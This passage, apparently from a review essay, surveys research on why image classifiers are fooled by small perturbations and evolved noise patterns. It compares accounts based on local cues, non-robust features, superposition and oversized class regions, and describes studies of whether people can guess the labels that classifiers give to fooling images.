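| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture but nearly three-quarters when the object's parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of parts. Texture mattered more in networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where classes such as fields consist of texture.

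The test also has weaknesses. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing removed only about half of the texture, so the networks may depend on texture more than the last column suggests. Shuffling adds artificial edges, which could mislead a network in other ways.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 images are hard to recognise. When networks could choose any ImageNet class, instead of only the 16 categories, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers were neither. A ratio computed from only the shape and texture answers can also mislead, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

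Their replacement has 6,000 source images from 20 classes, half of them recognisable mainly by shape and half mainly by texture, and tests the two cues in separate pictures. The network scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But a network that can use either cue alone might still favour texture when both are present, so this result does not directly contradict the one from 2018.

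The dispute over texture bias matters less to the second view than it seems. A wheel is a shape and elephant skin is a texture, but both are local, and a classifier that accepts either without the rest of the object is vulnerable to fooling images. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the whole object was cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The evidence against a texture bias does not contradict this, although the newer networks in the table are clearly less tolerant of missing structure than a BagNet would be, or at least less dependent on the smallest parts.

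### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbations that change a photograph's label contain real evidence for the class. This is much harder to believe of perturbations than of visible features such as fingers and wheels, because perturbations usually look like faint noise.

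Their definitions start with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the limit allows:

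average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature is useful, but small changes to the image can stop it from agreeing with the label. Suppose the amount of orange in an image agrees with the label "starfish" by 0.6 on average, and an attacker can reduce this by only 0.1. That leaves 0.5, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might agree by 0.5, but the attacker can reduce this by 0.9 because tiny changes to all those pixels add up. That leaves −0.4, so the pattern now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy on unaltered photographs.

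To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the photograph "cat".
3. Store the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
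4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier on the result.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, each photograph received a new class at random, so the visible object was unrelated to the label. In the other, all photographs of a class received the same wrong label; all dogs might be labeled cats, for example. A classifier that learned from the visible objects in this second version would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero.

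| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The new classifiers recognised dogs even though they had never been trained on a correctly labelled image of a dog. They could only have learned this from the perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the class.

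The same idea could explain transfer. If the features are present in the photographs and not specific to one network, other networks will learn them too and misclassify images with the same perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

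They also tested the reverse case, starting with an adversarially trained classifier. They built a dataset containing, as nearly as they could manage, only the features this classifier used. A new network trained normally on that dataset resisted some attacks, as it should if the vulnerability comes partly from the data. Later work weakened this half of the evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a stronger set of attacks, and in one test the new network's robust accuracy was only 3.5% at a limit of 4/255.

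### Perturbations that work but teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful features. It doesn't show that all of them do, or that a perturbation needs them in order to work. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations designed to leave them out. At each step, an ordinary attack moves the image towards the target class according to one network. Nakkiran's attack also moves it towards the correct class according to ten other networks trained on the same data. In symbols, it lowers

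loss of the target label on the attacked network + average loss of the correct label on the ten others

Any pattern that pushes all the networks toward the target class raises the second term, so the attack avoids such patterns and uses ones that work only on the one network. Both attacks succeeded nearly every time on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---:|---:|
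| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New classifier's accuracy after relabelled training | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row shows the results of repeating the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels. After training on Nakkiran's perturbations, the new classifier gave 75.9% of ordinary photographs the wrong label it had been taught for the visible object. It had learned almost nothing about the correct classes.

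Nakkiran also showed that adversarial images can arise with no fragile features in the data. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the training images, but training it until it had memorised the wrong labels made it vulnerable, and changes of 0.01 then altered its answer for almost every test image.

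In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such perturbations exist and said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other classifiers, and that classifiers trained on them don't learn to recognize normal images, as their account of transfer predicts. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of classifiers' everyday vulnerability comes from useful features and how much from other causes. Ordinary attacks probably exploit both, because they follow the gradient whatever produces it.

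Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned part of the original result. A perturbation that changes a classifier's answer from "dog" to "plane" might make the image slightly bluer, because planes appear against the sky. Blue is an ordinary, robust feature, and a new classifier could learn from the faint trace of it. Goh estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment with random labels. They are a less likely explanation when every image of a class gets the same wrong label, because the much stronger visible features would then all lead the new classifier to wrong answers.

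### Whether the features are real

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers mixtures whose fragile part is unrelated to the class. Suppose a feature is 0.8 times the amount of orange plus 0.6 times a faint signal that has nothing to do with starfish. If orange agrees with the label by 0.6, the mixture agrees by 0.48 and counts as useful. If an attacker can shift the faint signal by 5, the mixture falls by 3 and counts as non-robust, even though the signal the attacker changed is not evidence of a starfish. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that the relabelling experiment rules out such mixtures as a full explanation, since a classifier trained on meaningless signals would not recognise ordinary photographs. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it.

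Li and colleagues proposed a stricter test, under which a real feature should be useful to networks that learn in different ways. They built one dataset containing mainly a classifier's robust features and another containing mainly its non-robust ones. They trained networks on each dataset by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three learn without labels, either by matching altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden parts or by removing added noise. To measure how much each network had learned about the classes, they put a simple classifier on top of it and expressed the result as a share of what the same method learns from ordinary images.

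On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of their usefulness under all four methods, while the non-robust features fell to 30.7% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Similarly, adversarial images transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

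However, a shortcut can still be evidence. Fingers predict "tench" in ImageNet whether or not a network that fills in hidden parts of images would learn them. Li and colleagues showed that non-robust features are less widely useful than robust ones, which limits the second view without refuting it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that non-robust features may be of several kinds. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but normally occur with meaningful ones, while others respond to accidental artefacts of the dataset.

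### Superposition, the main rival

A perturbation might also raise a network's reading of "cat" without adding anything that belongs to cats. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, that is, to a particular mixture of neurons. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 100 features, some of the directions must overlap, and activating one feature then slightly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

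reading of j = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (overlap of i and j)

where aᵢ is how active feature i is. The first term is the real signal and the second is interference.

Suppose that 100 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might activate two of them at a strength of 0.5, which adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the target's reading. The network can learn to subtract a small amount like this. An attacker instead raises all 100 features by 0.05 each. Each change adds only 0.005 to the reading, but together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The network now treats the target feature as half present in an image that contains none of it. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead.

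Small changes to many features add up, just as small changes to many pixels do in the 2014 argument. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can build up because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. On this account, perturbations look like noise to people because they consist of parts of many unrelated features, connected only by the overlapping directions in which the network stores them.

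Superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of individually useful features. If a new network stores its features in a similar arrangement, the perturbations would produce the same false signals of "cat" in it, and it could learn to connect those signals with the label. The experiment's success therefore doesn't prove that the perturbations contain evidence of cats.

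### What toy models show

Researchers can control superposition exactly in very small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis used one trained to compress 100 input features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct all 100. When most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store more of them because they seldom interfere. As the researchers made features rarer, superposition increased and the networks generally became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped at the point where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

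Conversely, adversarial training made the toy networks more robust and reduced the number of features they stored. Some networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so exactly how the features overlap probably matters too.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out what the best attack on a toy classifier should look like. Each class has a direction w in the narrow layer, and the classifier's score for a class measures how far the layer's activity points that way. To turn class A into class B, the attacker should change the input for each class i in proportion to

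(overlap of i and B) − (overlap of i and A)

Take five classes whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle, in the order A, B, C, D, E. The overlap between neighbours is 0.31, and between classes two steps apart it is −0.81. The formula gives −0.69 for A and +0.69 for B, as expected, but it also gives +1.12 for C, −1.12 for E and 0 for D. The most efficient way to make the network mistake A for B is to raise the evidence for C and lower the evidence for E, even though neither is involved in the mistake.

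Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, scoring between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical directions and random perturbations score about 0. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction at right angles to the rest, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial images.

The toy classifiers also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised the figure to 33%. A stronger pattern, in which neighbouring classes tended to appear together, made all the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

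### What real networks show

The evidence from real image classifiers is much weaker. Nobody can yet list all the features of a network such as ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure its superposition directly, and they had no way of changing it. Instead, they compared versions of ResNet18 that had undergone adversarial training at different strengths, using the errors of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and its errors should be larger when the layer packs in more features. The errors were smaller for the more robust versions, which is consistent with less superposition.

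This result covers only one direction, from robustness to superposition, and it also fits the account that Gorton and Lewis want to replace. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, then the network has fewer features to store, which makes the autoencoder's task easier. Gorton and Lewis also found that images attacked by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as ordinary images did. An attack that works through many small overlaps would be expected to have this effect, but the single-step attack raised the number by only 2%.

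Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with an artificially narrow layer just before the output, and checked whether the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack affected the scores of uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two neurons for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. The networks with two neurons were also less accurate, classifying 58.7% of images correctly, against 89.3% for those with ten.

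Attacks still succeeded on the networks with ten neurons, but overlaps in the last layer did little to explain them. The interference may happen in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not examine, or the attacks may have another cause. Results were similar in networks without a narrow layer, where the correlation was 0.14 with mild regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, and rose to 0.79 when a heavy penalty forced the network to use only a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and that it adds to the non-robust features account rather than replacing it.

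### Telling features from interference

The two accounts make mostly the same predictions, including that adversarial images transfer and that adversarial training simplifies what a network stores. They differ on whether the perturbation or pattern would be evidence for the class outside the network.

To test whether a perturbation that raises the score for "cat" contains real evidence of cats, a researcher could measure how strongly it is present in thousands of new, unaltered photographs and see whether the measurement separates cats from everything else. If it does, the perturbation contains a useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues defined the term. If the perturbation consists of fragments of unrelated features, those fragments should predict other things and not cats. The simplest version of the test multiplies the perturbation by each photograph pixel by pixel and adds up the results.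 This would miss features that depend on combinations of pixels, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that the perturbation lacks a useful feature.

Another way is to change the overlaps and leave the data alone. If interference is the main cause, giving each feature more room should make a network harder to fool, as it did in the toy models. If the features are real, it should make little difference, because however the network stores a pattern, the pattern still predicts the class and a tiny change can still reverse it. This test requires a way to control superposition in full-sized networks, which Gorton and Lewis did not have.

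Researchers could also tell the accounts apart by testing whether attacks transfer between networks that use the same features but store them differently. In the toy classifiers with independent inputs, every network used the same evidence and most attacks still failed to transfer, which favours interference. The agreement between two copies of AlexNet can't distinguish the accounts, because the copies may well have shared both their features and the overlaps between them.

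None of these relabelling or superposition experiments used the evolved patterns that people see as wallpaper or static, but the relabelling experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher would train a new network only on fooling images, each with the label that the first classifier gave it, and test it on photographs. The new network should have a different design and, given what Li and colleagues found, perhaps a different training method, so that the two networks don't share the same overlaps. If the new network identified real starfish better than chance, the orange and blue pattern would have contained evidence of a starfish.

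## Third view: each class covers far too much of image space

Salvatore and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that fooling images and small perturbations both work because each class region covers far too much of image space. A class region is the set of all possible images that a classifier assigns to one class with high confidence. If the region for "cat" extends through image space in almost every direction, it contains a vast number of images that look like static, so a search that starts from noise soon finds a fooling image. The region also passes close to every photograph of a dog, so a tiny change can move the photograph into it.

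A classifier cannot assign more than 50% confidence to each of two classes for the same image, so the regions of ten classes never overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of image space. The view depends on how close the regions come to other points in the space. With thousands of pixel values, a region can take up very little of the space and still be close to almost every point in it.

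### Earlier arguments from geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet the nearest error to a point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The researchers proved that if any classifier makes errors on a share e of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

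Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect classifier for the same spheres that also withstands attacks. The limit doesn't seem to explain errors on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone doesn't explain why they were so close.

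Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. They used a theorem about how quickly a set grows when every point within a distance ε is added to it. If the set takes up a share v of image space, the enlarged set takes up at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + 2.51 × ε)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. Take a region that covers one millionth of image space, so that Φ⁻¹(v) is −4.75. With ε = 3, the enlarged region covers at least Φ(2.77), or 99.7% of the space. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 3 means changing each pixel value by about 2 out of 255.

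However, nearly all of those images are random static, and a classifier has to be robust on photographs. The theorem guarantees adversarial images for photographs only if each class is spread widely through image space. It also assumes the classifier labels every image. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a "don't know" option could shrink the labelled part of the space, although an attacker could still alter photographs so that the classifier answers "don't know". They concluded that robustness depends mainly on how the images are distributed, not on the number of pixels. As evidence, they proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating each pixel does not change the best robustness a classifier can achieve relative to image size.

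Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, started from the opposite assumption, that real images vary in few directions, which leaves an attacker many other directions in which to move away from them. Real images do seem to be tightly clustered. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, fitted a box around the images of each class in three datasets and calculated its volume. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose, and with these volumes the 2018 formula guarantees nothing. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) had proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is clustered in this way.

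Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. Fooling an adversarially trained network that identified vegetable seeds, on 90% of the photographs it had labelled correctly, took a change of about 6.6 out of 255 per pixel value at 64 by 64 pixels but only 1.2 at 400 by 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design of the networks or geometry combined with the data. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to the trained classifier, which could in principle learn smaller class regions.

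### Measuring a class region

Salvatore and colleagues defined a CIFAR-10 class region as all images that the network assigns to the class with at least 90% confidence. To sample a region, they started with random noise, in which each pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They then followed the gradient, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done from a near-blank image, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1 and stopping as soon as the confidence reached 90%. They did this from up to a million starting images per class.

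A region of this kind has some thickness in every direction, so in the strict sense it always has as many dimensions as image space. The researchers therefore estimated an effective dimension in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along D directions at right angles to each other, chosen so that variation in one direction is uncorrelated with variation in another:

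participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If three directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 144 / 48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144 / 102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a region with d dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is more than 10% further away in 39% of cases with 10 dimensions, but in only 0.007% with 100. The method needs an enormous number of samples when d is large, so its results for class regions are lower bounds.

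For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, or about 24 by the neighbour method. On ImageNet, where the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80%, the class regions of a ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers measured the region of images that it confidently matches to a caption. These regions were also vast, and images sampled from them looked like noise. The region for the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was just as large. This result is hard to explain under the second view, because CLIP had no photographs of the gibberish to learn features from. But CLIP turns any text into a list of numbers, and the list for a meaningless caption may still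 overlap with features it learned from real captions.

### From dimension to distance

To show why a large dimension should bring a region close to every image, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a simplified case. They treated the region as a flat, filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in an image space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is then approximately

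(D − d) / 6 + (max(0, √(d/6) − R))²

where R is the region's typical radius. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the region has no extent, so that an image has to move exactly the right amount in each. The 6 arises because the image and the region's centre both vary at random, with a variance of 1/12 per pixel value.

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052 / 6, or about 509. Spread evenly over the image, this is a change of about 104 out of 255 to each pixel value, which would destroy a photograph. With d = 3,060, the first term is 12 / 6 = 2. Spread evenly, this is a change of about 6.5 out of 255 to each pixel value, which is less than 8/255, the usual cap for small perturbations.

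The second term adds the distance that remains in the region's own d directions if the region is too narrow to reach the image. For d = 3,060, √(d/6) is 22.6, so the term adds nothing if the radius is at least 22.6, about 7 if it is 20, and 510 if it is close to zero. In the last case the total rises to 512, the same as for a tiny region with 20 dimensions. A region must be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything. The participation ratio does not measure width, since doubling a region's size leaves the ratio unchanged.

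For this reason, the distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured directly are more informative. The average squared distance from random noise to the class region was about 600 for networks with the smallest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the largest. These figures are upper bounds, because following the gradient does not always lead to the nearest point. Distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter from photographs of other classes than from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. This is the best evidence that the regions containing so much static are also the ones close to photographs.

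### Eighteen networks compared

If large class regions cause the vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies had been published. Nearly all of the networks had been adversarially trained. By both measures, the dimension of the class regions fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trend.

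The researchers also looked at the sampled images themselves. The table shows four of the networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of class regions | Samples that people can recognise |
|---:|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | None |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Horse, dog and deer |

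Although every search started from noise, some produced recognisable animals, but only in the smallest regions of the most robust networks. Even these networks had an average participation ratio of about 250 over the ten classes, roughly 25 times that of photographs. The directions in which the networks' samples varied most matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

### How much the measure depends on the noise

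The random noise that starts each search already has a participation ratio of 3,072, because every pixel value varies independently and by the same amount. If the search changes the noise only slightly before the confidence reaches 90%, the samples keep nearly all of that variation. A short distance therefore produces a high measured dimension almost automatically, so their correlation is weak evidence that dimension determines distance.

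Starting from photographs would probably give a very different figure. If thousands of photographs of dogs were each altered just enough for a standard network to label them cats with 90% confidence, the results would all belong to the "cat" region. But they would vary in much the same way as the original photographs, so their participation ratio would be near 10. The figure of 3,060 describes the part of the region that a search reaches from noise. It shows that this part contains a huge variety of static, which must be true if the view is to explain fooling images. For small perturbations, support for the view has to come from the distances measured from photographs.

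One would also expect a dimension near 3,060 from any classifier that ignores most of the ways an image can vary. For example, a linear classifier with ten classes depends on only nine gaps between scores, so it responds to at most nine directions in image space. Following its gradient changes the noise only in those directions. Even if this removed all the variation in them, the participation ratio would still be 3,063.

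Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured class regions starting from a training photograph of another class instead of noise. They chose a number of directions at random and searched for the target class by changing the photograph only in those directions. The fewer directions the search needed, the larger the region's dimension. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 random directions out of 3,072 were usually enough to reach 50% confidence, so each class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. This supports the claim that the regions are vast. But the method measures how wide a region appears from the starting photograph, and closer regions appear wider, so it does not separate size from closeness either.

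In this earlier work, better networks had larger regions. The dimension rose with more training images and with wider networks, and it was lower for networks trained on random labels. Across many networks, a higher dimension correlated with better accuracy on noisy images and on images with 15 other kinds of damage. The 2026 paper found a correlation in the opposite direction, though Fort and Ganguli co-wrote both papers. Both correlations may hold, because resisting random damage is different from resisting an attacker, and the 2026 comparison covers a much wider range of dimensions. But a smaller class region is not, in general, a sign of a better classifier.

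### Whether large regions are the cause

Adversarial training could have produced both the smaller regions and the higher robust accuracy in the 18-network comparison, without either causing the other. It teaches a network to keep its labels when an attacker alters the training photographs, which pushes the regions of other classes away from those photographs. The comparison therefore cannot show that shrinking the regions made the networks robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions.

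The second network in the table kept 43% robust accuracy even though all its class regions had more than 1,000 dimensions. This counts against the strongest form of the claim, that robustness is impossible unless the regions' dimension falls towards that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues could answer that 43% is still far from robust.

A clearer exception is Tanay and Griffin's artificial problem, in which a linear classifier judged only whether the right half of an image was black or white. No small perturbation could fool it. But its region for "white" must contain countless images of static whose right half is somewhat brighter than average, and by the participation ratio that region would have nearly as many dimensions as image space. So a classifier can be easy to trick with fooling images even when small perturbations to the images it was built for don't fool it, at least if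 the classes are as different as black and white.

### Why the regions might be so large

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggests how classifiers could end up with such regions. It compares neural networks with the best possible classifier for the same task and proves that, under certain assumptions, a network can withstand a perturbation only about 1/√n as large as the best classifier can, where n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, that would be about 1/55.

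In the simplest example from Gao and colleagues, each of n classes has a single random point in n dimensions. For n = 3,072, any two points are about 78 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point can withstand a perturbation of about 39. A network trained to output 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others can instead recognise each point by the small part of it that no combination of the other points can reproduce. The attacker then needs to change only that part, and the size of the change does not grow with n. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network bases its decision on a small portion of the available evidence.

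Researchers trained small linear networks with 12 inputs on a related task. In the 18 runs that fitted the theory's assumptions, the networks withstood perturbations that were on average 36% as large as the best classifier could withstand, close to the predicted 33%. The exact proofs assume random data and mostly linear networks, and the argument for deep networks is looser.

The paper is about distances and does not measure class regions, but its idea is consistent with very large regions. If a network does not use some direction in image space, moving an image in that direction changes neither its label nor the network's confidence, so the class region continues until the pixel values reach their limits. A network that uses few directions therefore has very large regions. When the University of Iowa (2026) announced the result in February, Lu said that the fragility is not just due to non-robust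 features in the training data. On this account, a non-robust feature may be part of a robust feature, and a network would be harder to fool if it also used the rest of that feature.

### What the view predicts for defences

If the third view is right, a defence that leaves the class regions at their present size will eventually fail, because some small change will always move an image into the wrong region. A defence that shrinks the regions should make the network harder to fool with small perturbations, including kinds not used in its training, and searches that start from noise should either produce recognisable objects or find nothing. If a defence made a network highly robust to perturbations of photographs but the network still labelled static confidently, the two problems would need separate explanations.

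The most direct test would be to train a network to have smaller class regions without showing it any adversarial images. The training would have to reduce the regions' width as well as their dimension, since a narrow region can be far away whatever its dimension. If robust accuracy rose, the regions' size would be a cause of the vulnerability. If robust accuracy stayed near zero, the small regions of today's robust networks would more likely be a by-product of adversarial training.

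## Do people see in the patterns what classifiers see?

If an evolved pattern contains real evidence for the label "starfish", people may be able to notice it too. Researchers can test this by showing people the pattern and asking them to guess the classifier's label. If people guess correctly more often than chance, the pattern contains something linked to the class that people can also see, as the second view predicts. If they don't, the result is less informative, because the label could come from a quirk of that one network or from a useful feature too subtle for people to see.

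### Guessing the machine's label

For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments, most with about 200 people. In all but one, they told participants that a machine names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answers. The first experiment used 48 of the CPPN patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and another pattern's label chosen at random. For example, participants might choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob.

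Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and 98% of them picked it more often than chance. They tended to reject AlexNet's label for only three of the 48 patterns.

A golden blob might suggest "bagel" merely because of its colour, so Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Still, 91% of participants did better than chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen at once, 88% did, and 90% did when the instructions simply asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

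In the test with evolved static, participants saw eight images at once and picked the one that best fitted a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins for comparison. Eighty-one percent of them did better than chance. Participants improved as the test went on, and Zhou and Firestone suggest this was because they grew more familiar with such images. But the same eight images appeared every time, so participants could also have improved by ruling out the ones they had already picked.

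### How strong the agreement is

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people who beat chance does not measure how often people agreed with the network. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses gets one right on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who got at least two right, plus half of those who got exactly one. By this measure, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with AlexNet.

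Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

| Images | Answer options | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
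| Evolved patterns ("What is this?") | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with misleading colours | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

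When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with AlexNet about five times as often as they would have by guessing, but they disagreed with it on nine patterns out of ten. None of the 335 participants in those two experiments agreed with it on as many as half of the patterns.

The agreement also came mostly from some of the patterns. The one that AlexNet labels "chain-link fence" looks like a fence. The one it labels "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles, which would suit several other classes too. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. On average, AlexNet's label was the ninth or tenth most popular of the 48. If people's choices had been unrelated to AlexNet's labels, it would have come about 24th.

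### Why the two studies disagree

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. In the first, everyone saw the same ten evolved patterns with four labels each. Half of the participants chose between the network's label and three random ones. The other half chose between the network's label and three that the researchers had picked, each naming an object that shared a visible feature with the pattern. One pattern labelled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve, so its other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 25% in both cases.

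The patterns were identical in both groups, so the choice of wrong answers caused the drop. People seem to use colours and curves to rule labels out, which works only if the wrong labels look different. The network gave its label more than 99% confidence even though its 1,000 classes included all the similar ones. Zhou and Firestone's test with AlexNet's second choice did not reveal this effect, probably because the class a network ranks second is not always the one people find most tempting.

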